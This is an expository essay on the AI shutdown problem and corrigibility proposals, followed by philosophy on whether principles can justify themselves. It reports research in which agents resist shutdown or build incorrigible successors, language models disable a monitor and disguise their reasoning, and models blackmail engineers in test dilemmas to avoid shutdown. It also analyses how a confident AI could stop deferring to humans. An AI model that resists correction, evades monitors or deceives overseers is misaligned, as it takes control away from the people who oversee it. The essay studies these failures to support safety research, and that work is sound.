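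These demands are consistent because they depend on who makes the decision. Suppose the engineers responsible for the reservoir program decide to replace it with one that nobody can override. A corrigible program lets them do so, but it does not install such a replacement itself.

A rule of obeying shutdown commands does not guarantee its own preservation. A program could obey every command it receives and still build a successor with no off switch, if nobody has commanded it not to. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) therefore includes preservation in its definition of a corrigible agent. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates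 new agents.

They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and asked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or to get others to press it.
- It has reason to build successors and subordinate agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
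- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties could solve this. An agent penalized for deceiving its programmers still has a reason to mislead them, so it will look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no such reason.

### Compensation for being shut down

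One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when its programmers press a button. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to stop them from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward to make the two outcomes equally good. Let N be the agent's normal utility and S a utility that favours shutting down properly. For each action a, the agent receives

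N if nobody presses the button

S + E(N, given a and no press) − E(S, given a and a press) if somebody does.

The added terms give the agent the value it would have expected to achieve if the button had not been pressed, and subtract the value it expects to get from S. An agent that sees the button pressed still shuts down, because by then the added terms are fixed and only S depends on what it does next.

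Soares and colleagues proved that this agent will not accept any loss, however small, to make its successors obey shutdown commands. In their example, the agent is about to write software for heavy construction machinery. In the invented numbers below, making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes a little extra work.

| | Machines that stop | Machines that do not stop |
|---|---|---|
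| Expected N without a press | 99 | 100 |
| Expected S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation after a press | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers the machines that do not stop, whether or not it expects the button to be pressed. Runaway machinery is a disaster under S, but the compensation exactly cancels that loss.

The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press rises to 10. The compensation rises with it, so the agent builds the arm.

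Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the technique. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of N until someone presses the button cannot also use resources to maintain its successors' off switches. Requiring it to preserve shutdown above all else would not work either, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

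Later designs have done better on this point. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes a variant called causal indifference, which gives an agent reason to be ready for shutdown and to avoid building incorrigible subordinates. In Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the shutdown behaviour is part of the reward function, so the agent's usual reason to protect its goal is also a reason to preserve that behaviour. This result depends on several conditions, including physical safeguards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), by contrast, treats the preservation of safety measures as beyond its scope.

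### Making refusal free

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) builds a corrigible version of almost any goal. Hudson first lets the agent refuse updates without giving anything up, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing people from sending them. An update is any change to the agent's goal, including shutdown. Hudson then changes the reward so that each action earns the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus if the agent actually accepts them.

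Hudson's example is a program that moves across a grid towards a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request, and it can take a detour to press a button that disables the requests. With invented values and a bonus of 1, its options might look like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 3 | 11 |
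| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

Under the transformed goal, the program goes directly to the target and shuts down if it receives a request. It chooses its route as if it would refuse the request, so the detour would only waste time.

The transformed agent pursues only its immediate reward, which it receives when it chooses an action, before the action has any effects. Hudson proved that this removes the incentive to tamper with its own goal. However, the agent may have no incentive to protect the transformed goal either. Its predictions assume that it will keep acting as the original goal directs, so it should expect the same value whether it keeps the transformed goal or restores the original. It would leave the transformed goal in place if restoring the original took any effort, but if it took none, the agent would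 be indifferent, like the "ignorant" agent of Everitt and colleagues, which could damage itself by accident. Hudson acknowledges a similar gap for actions that block updates without any effort, and advises designers to make the update system take at least a little effort to disrupt.

A corrigible agent could still create incorrigible successors. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives an agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. To achieve this, Hudson lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, which removes one reason to prefer incorrigible ones. A penalty larger than any possible gain deters it from creating them for other reasons, such as their slightly lower resource requirements.

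The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible. Hudson leaves a full definition to others, but suggests that designers could start by including the training of neural networks on incorrigible goals. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties still partly applies, because an agent might find an easy way to create a successor that the definition fails to cover. If the agent were unsure which actions counted, such a large penalty might also make it check endlessly, as they described.

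The main theorem applies only to goals that do not include their own preservation as an end in itself. Hudson's proof that the transformation does not reduce performance also assumes that outcomes depend on what an agent does, not on which goal it has. This assumption resembles the fairness assumptions used for decision theories.

Hudson trained 64 programs by each of five methods in a test based on the grid example, where the tile sent shutdown requests 90 per cent of the time. In the two situations where this tile was active, the transformed programs shut down on request in 89 and 92 per cent of runs, and no other method reached 10 per cent. Programs that could not refuse requests usually pressed the button that disabled the requests.

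Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When he told the models to pass the tests without getting caught and gave them a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1 per cent. But that prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, so the result mostly shows that they followed an instruction. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This drop is more informative because the prompt did not forbid disguise, although nearly all the attempts under the first prompt came from one model. None of the experiments tested recursive corrigibility.

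A transformed agent will also accept an update that makes it incorrigible, if the update comes through an approved channel. The principle then lasts only as long as the people who control the channel want it to. Hudson warns that they could use this power to serve narrow private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to decide who may send which updates.

### Trusting the person at the switch

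Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as a form of trust, where one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. Their theorems about updateless decision theory concern an agent's trust in its own later self. A corrigible AI system would instead trust a human, and so would not want to interfere when someone comes to alter it or shut it down. The theorems do not yet cover this case, which they propose as a future application.

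An AI system could have good reason for such trust if it wanted what the human wants but was unsure what that was. Hudson cites a 2017 result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showing that such a system will accept shutdown, because the human's request is evidence that shutting down is best.

Some invented numbers show how this trust could fail. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and stopping is worth 0. An AI system that is 60 per cent sure the plan is good expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from going ahead. Suppose it could instead let a human decide, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Letting the human decide is worth

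0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 if the human is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. But if the system becomes 95 per cent sure of its plan, going ahead is worth 9 and letting the human decide is worth 9.5 − 10e. It should then defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

A system that accepts correction for this reason will therefore stop when it becomes confident enough, as a person may stop deferring to a friend whose judgement now seems worse than their own. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but designers most want corrigibility when that confidence is misplaced. Soares and colleagues imagined a system whose programmers mistakenly gave it the goal of maximising people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried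 to stop it from drugging people, because it is not uncertain about the goal itself.

### Values that a language model might reconsider

These proposals assume that developers write an agent's utility function. Developers instead train a language model to behave well, and it might later reconsider what it has learned. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, proposed a way this could happen. An agent working on a long task needs to notice when a plan is failing and choose another. If it learns to step back whenever reconsidering would change its priorities, it might also reconsider the commitments that make it safe, such as its willingness to accept correction, and drop any that no longer seemed justified.

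The researchers tested for two warning signs in OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. To study stepping back, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations, starting with a method that could not work. They interrupted each solution at intervals to ask whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched methods, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. But differently worded questions produced quite different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose between them.

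To study unstable preferences, the researchers asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. A model sometimes preferred one card to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. GPT-4 had fewer of these cycles. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six versions of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo did so less consistently.

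Lucassen and colleagues suggested that more capable models might be more likely to abandon unstable values after reflecting on them, but they called their results very preliminary. The experiment compared only two models, and removing an inconsistency about playing cards is very different from giving up a commitment to accept correction. The researchers also acknowledged that GPT-4 might be approaching a stable set of preferences that included corrigibility.

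Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour might make its values less fragile. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good responses reduced blackmail from 22 per cent to 15 per cent, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3 per cent.

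In another of the training sets, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Although the model was never in the dilemma itself, this training reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The model therefore seems to have learned something more general from the advice training, though the study measured what models did in particular situations, not whether they would choose to keep their values.

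Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, partway through its development, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The effects appeared in situations similar to those in the documents but tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the kind of document used made little difference. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

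Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the model should act and why. In the version published in January 2026, the company says it hopes Claude will endorse the values it describes after careful reflection. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident that its own ethical reasoning favours undermining it. Anthropic gives reasons for accepting correction but does not want Claude's acceptance to depend on them. If it did, a model that became sure of its own values would have a reason to stop accepting correction, like the AI system that was 95 per cent sure of its plan.

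## Does passing its own test justify a principle?

People who expect the future to resemble the past often defend this way of reasoning by pointing out that it has usually worked. The philosopher Max Black thought that such a defence could provide real support. His rule of induction permits an argument from "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B" to "the next A will probably be B". He applied the rule to its own record:

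1. In most cases examined in a wide variety of conditions, using this rule on true premises has led to a true conclusion.
2. So the next use of this rule on true premises will probably lead to a true conclusion.

Black denied that this was circular in the usual sense, because the conclusion does not appear among the premises. The result was also not guaranteed. If the rule had usually failed, its record would have counted against it, so he thought a good record must count in its favour.

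In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957), Wesley Salmon replied to Black with the reverse rule, counter-induction, which permits an argument from "most As have not been B" to "the next A will probably be B". Someone who follows it and has usually found the morning bus late will expect it to be on time tomorrow. Counter-induction has usually failed, so its followers can argue that it will probably succeed next time. Like Black's argument, this one has a true premise and follows the rule it supports.

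The two rules make opposite predictions from the same evidence, so one succeeds whenever the other fails. We can therefore work out what each rule would predict about itself, whether its past predictions have succeeded or failed.

| Record so far | Induction's prediction about itself | Counter-induction's prediction about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Induction has usually succeeded | success | success |
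| Counter-induction has usually succeeded | failure | failure |

Both rules pass the test or both fail it, so the test can never show which one to use.

Black would have rejected counter-induction on independent grounds. He also accepted that his argument could not answer David Hume, who asked why anyone should trust induction at all. Black claimed only that if we already have reason to think an inductive rule is fairly good, we can use it to discover that it is even better. In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon replies that we would first need a justified starting point, and he doubts that Black had found one.

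### Using a rule to defend the rule

An argument is premise-circular if it assumes its conclusion as a premise. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is correct. Black's argument is rule-circular but not premise-circular.

Salmon shows how little a rule-circular argument may prove with an example from deductive logic. "Affirming the consequent" is the mistake of inferring p from "if p, then q" and q. For example, someone might infer that it has rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, forgetting that a street cleaner may have passed. Yet the mistake can support itself:

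1. If affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black.
2. Coal is black.
3. So affirming the consequent is valid.

Both premises are true, at least if any conditional with a true conclusion counts as true, and the inference follows the rule it is meant to justify. Salmon concludes that no rule-circular argument establishes anything of interest, because we have reason to accept the inference only if we already accept the rule.

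But we cannot justify every rule before using it, as Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed in 1895. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept that two sides of a triangle are equal. The Tortoise grants two premises:

- Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- The two sides are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and asks Achilles to write down a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this too, but then asks for a fourth, that if the first three are true, the conclusion is true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps.

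Adding premises cannot replace drawing the conclusion, so at some point a reasoner has to use a rule of inference without first having argued for it. Carroll's story does not show which rule this should be, since someone who habitually affirms the consequent also stops adding premises and draws a conclusion.

### When a rule needs no argument

Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, defends some rule-circular arguments. Any argument for a rule as basic as modus ponens, which permits inferring q from p and "if p, then q", seems to use that rule at some step. Boghossian argues that if this ruled out every justification of modus ponens, nobody would be entitled to use it, and every belief that depends on deduction would be unjustified, including the sceptic's own conclusion. Observation can't solve the problem, because people also need logic to work out which system of logic best fits what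 they observe.

Boghossian's answer depends on what makes words meaningful. Someone who is never willing to infer q from p and "if p, then q" (modus ponens) probably doesn't mean by "if" what other people mean. Without a disposition to make this inference, nobody could even consider whether modus ponens is valid. Boghossian concludes that people may use a rule that gives a word its meaning without first arguing for the rule. An argument that uses the rule can then justify their belief that the rule is valid.

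Boghossian's condition excludes some absurd rules that could otherwise justify themselves. One is the rule "from any statement, infer that all snow is white". Its followers can assume any statement and use the rule to conclude that all snow is white. They can then say that if the statement is true, all snow is white, so the rule never leads from truth to falsehood. But the rule isn't part of the meaning of "all" or "snow", so the condition doesn't entitle anyone to use it.

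Boghossian concedes that his argument will not persuade anyone who doubts modus ponens, because they will reject the step that uses it. He concludes that people can be justified in a belief even if they cannot convince a determined sceptic. He also acknowledges that his theory of meaning has unsolved problems, including how to tell which rules give a word its meaning.

Even if Boghossian is right about logic, his defence does not obviously extend to other principles. A follower of counter-induction can understand the words "most" and "next", and someone can know what "paperclip" means without wanting paperclips.

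In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick was more interested in explaining fundamental principles than in persuading people to accept them. We usually explain a law by deriving it from a deeper one, so the deepest law must either have no explanation or explain itself. Suppose the deepest law is that every law-like statement with a certain feature is true, and that this law has the feature too. Its own truth is then an instance of the law. Nozick called this self-subsumption.

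Robert Nozick did not think that self-subsumption, in which a principle applies to itself, proved the principle true. "Every sentence of exactly eight words is true" has exactly eight words, so it applies to itself. But it is false, because "Grass is purple and snow is always black" also has eight words and is false. Self-subsumption may explain why a true principle needs nothing deeper to support it, but we need some other way to find out whether the principle is true.

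### Judging a mind with that same mind

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people should question even their most basic methods of reasoning, and that they must use their present minds to do it. Even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be their own. He imagined creatures who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep a method that never works, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their rule makes another failure less likely. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no argument could convince something with no methods of reasoning at all, such as a rock.

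He nevertheless distinguished this kind of reflection from ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose a sheet of paper has two sentences on it, "Everything on this sheet is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." Nothing connects the writing to any helium, so the figure could be right only by coincidence. We have more reason to trust our brains, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that kept expecting the opposite of what happened. Yudkowsky conceded that people use their present methods of reasoning to learn about natural selection, and that most randomly generated minds would probably be wrong even after making their beliefs coherent.

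The appeal to evolution is much weaker as a defence of values. A creature that misjudged where predators were would probably have died, which gives us some reason to trust our beliefs about such things. But natural selection favoured any desires that led to more descendants, whether or not they were desires for what is good.

Hume had found a different kind of self-support in morality. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he traced moral approval to sympathy, which leads people to approve of traits that are useful or pleasant to their owners or to others. He thought the moral sense is itself useful and pleasant, so people who judge it by its own standards approve of it. But he thought that reason, judged by its own standards, undermines itself. Anyone who makes a judgement should allow for the chance of a mistake, then for the chance of a mistake in that allowance, and so on. He argued that this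 would eventually leave no confidence in the original judgement.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard finds a test of morality in this contrast. Moral feelings pass if people can still endorse them once they understand where those feelings come from and what they lead to. Yudkowsky wants reflection to help people find the truth, but on the view that Korsgaard finds in Hume, passing the test gives moral feelings their authority rather than providing evidence of some further moral fact.

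Korsgaard thinks Hume applied the test too broadly. In her example, a lawyer's client has died and left money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will, which no one else knows about, that leaves it all to a worthless nephew. Hume's test supports a general disposition to respect wills, but the lawyer can see that destroying the later will would do more good in this case. Korsgaard concludes that people must test each motive as they are about to act on it, and this leads her from Hume to Kant.

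### Too many principles pass

If reflective endorsement is enough to give a principle authority, incompatible principles can all have authority. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made this objection to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and endorses it on reflection. Korsgaard replied that the code does give him obligations, but that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he ought to give it up. Since the Mafioso's endorsement supports the code, her reply depends on her argument that every agent must value humanity.

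Yudkowsky points out that reasoners with incompatible priors, the probabilities they start with, can also each endorse their own prior. A reasoner with a strange prior will want its copies to have the same prior, or that prior updated on evidence.

We can use probabilities to see how much self-endorsement is worth as evidence. Suppose there are ten rival principles, exactly one of them is correct, and each is equally likely to be the one. (Some philosophers deny that any goal is correct, in which case the calculation would not apply to goals.) If all ten endorse themselves, learning that one of them does leaves its chance of being correct at 10 per cent. Now suppose that the correct principle would certainly endorse itself, but only six of the nine incorrect ones would. Each principle that passes then has a chance of

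0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 6/9) = 1/7,

or about 14 per cent. Self-endorsement is therefore evidence only so far as incorrect principles tend to fail. Nearly every goal passes, from Gandhi's to the paperclip maximiser's, so for goals it is worth very little.

### Self-endorsement as a filter

A defender of the test might retreat to the claim that failing counts against a principle, although passing does not count for it. This cannot be quite right. In the example, each principle has a 70 per cent chance of passing. Its chance of being correct is 1/7 if it passes and zero if it fails, and these average to the original figure:

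0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.1.

If failing its own test would lower our confidence in a principle, passing has to raise it, unless we knew the result in advance. Black made the same point about his rule's record. The defender can still say passing usually counts for little, because so many principles pass.

Failing should also count against a principle only if correct principles are less likely to fail than incorrect ones. Self-effacing theories do not meet this condition. The Self-interest Theory recommends its own rejection in Parfit's world of lie detectors but not in ours. If this counted against the theory, building a lie detector could help refute it and destroying the machine could restore it, though neither act affects whether the theory is correct. The filter should therefore ignore cases in which a theory recommends a rival because believing the rival is useful. It can still count cases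 in which a method rates a rival as more accurate, as Lewis's test of immodesty does.

We can also make any principle pass the filter by adding "and never abandon this rule". The addition makes no difference if the principle already recommended keeping itself, and otherwise it conflicts with the rest of the principle. The program that ran a relief fund, for example, could save more lives by replacing its aim with a fixed set of rules. If its designers had forbidden it to abandon its aim, it would have had to let the additional people it could have saved die. It would then be following a different principle, one that puts keeping that principle above saving lives. Passing the filter this way doesn't support a principle, because the same words could make any other principle pass.

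A better test is whether the rest of the principle supports the addition, as it sometimes does. For example, a man who wants to stop drinking may know that he reasons badly at parties, and he may do better with a rule that he refuses to reconsider there. His aim and his knowledge of this weakness justify the refusal.

### What else could support a principle?

Grounds that do not depend on a principle would help justify it. The philosopher Herbert Feigl distinguished between validating a rule, which means deriving it from rules we already accept, and vindicating it, which means showing that it suits a purpose. Hans Reichenbach tried to vindicate induction for the purpose of estimating long-run frequencies. Suppose the share of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin settles at 70 per cent. A person who always uses the share of heads observed so far as the estimate must eventually get as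 close to 70 per cent as anyone could wish. A person who instead uses the observed share of tails to estimate the share of heads will approach 30 per cent.

Reichenbach's defence shows by deduction alone that if the share of heads has a long-run frequency, inductive estimates will approach it. The defence therefore excludes counter-induction without relying on induction. But it does not prove that induction will work, since the share might never settle. It also puts no limit on how long the estimates may take to become accurate, and many other rules pass the same test. Salmon, who defended the approach, did not claim that anyone had yet given an adequate justification of induction.

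Carnap's methods of estimating the share of red balls in a bag all pass Reichenbach's test, except the one that ignores evidence completely. The methods with λ = 0 and λ = 10 give 0.8 and 0.65 after 8 red balls in 10 draws, but 0.8 and about 0.797 after 800 in 1,000. People who start with different methods can therefore reach nearly the same answer, and their agreement supports that answer if they did not copy one another or share a bias.

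Evidence need not make goals converge in the same way. Two machines could agree about every fact while one wants paperclips and the other wants staples. But better information removes support that depends on ignorance. An agent that refuses to pay Omega only because it believes in the eccentric judge has a weaker case for its policy once it learns there is no judge.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, Paul Christiano suggested building an AI system that defers to human judgement on questions such as which decision theory or prior to use. It could then adopt whatever people would endorse on reflection, instead of keeping what it started with. Christiano thought this more promising than getting every setting right in advance. The result would depend on how people reflect, and how well.

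The best-known account of how to do this is Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements to fit one another. They start with their considered judgements, those they make when they are well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form, in which people only smooth out irregularities in their initial judgements, from a wide form, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields such as psychology.

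This is a harder test than self-endorsement, because a principle has to fit judgements and theories that do not come from it. The philosopher Norman Daniels added a condition to keep the theories' support independent of those judgements. Suppose a woman believes that nobody should be very badly off, and defends a principle based on that belief with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she accepts the theory only because of her belief about the badly off, the theory adds nothing to her case.

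Critics object that a person's starting judgements may have no credibility. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath considered someone who sincerely judges that killing at random is a moral duty, and who might still hold that judgement after reaching equilibrium. Defenders reply that we can't exclude such judgements in advance without relying on standards that also need defending. They add that wide reflection gives people many chances to correct bad starting judgements, though it cannot guarantee that they will.

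Different people may also reach different equilibria, and one person may be able to reach several. T. M. Scanlon accepts that someone can follow the method conscientiously without being justified in the result. When two people disagree, he suggests that each find where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If both decisions still look equally good, he is willing to call both views equally justified. This reply is reasonable, but it means that reaching equilibrium does not settle which of the two principles to adopt.

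Agreement may not show that a principle is justified either. Peter Singer argues that many people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to save others because of emotions that evolved when all violence was at close range. If he is right, their agreement reflects shared ancestry rather than independent discoveries. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced even professional philosophers' judgements, and that reflection did not reduce the effect. A defender can reply that people should include these findings among the theories they consider, and revise the affected judgements.

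Singer and others complain that a method able to absorb every criticism in this way is nearly empty. Scanlon largely agrees that the method can do this, but he argues that it isn't empty, because it rules out treating any class of judgements as justified in advance.

The usual form of reflective equilibrium exempts one of its own requirements from revision. It defines equilibrium as agreement between a person's judgements and principles, so someone who concludes on reflection that ethics has no general principles can never reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that requires only that a person's judgements, whether general or particular, agree with one another. Someone who rejects general principles could meet that requirement, but the alternative still assumes that a person's judgements ought to agree.
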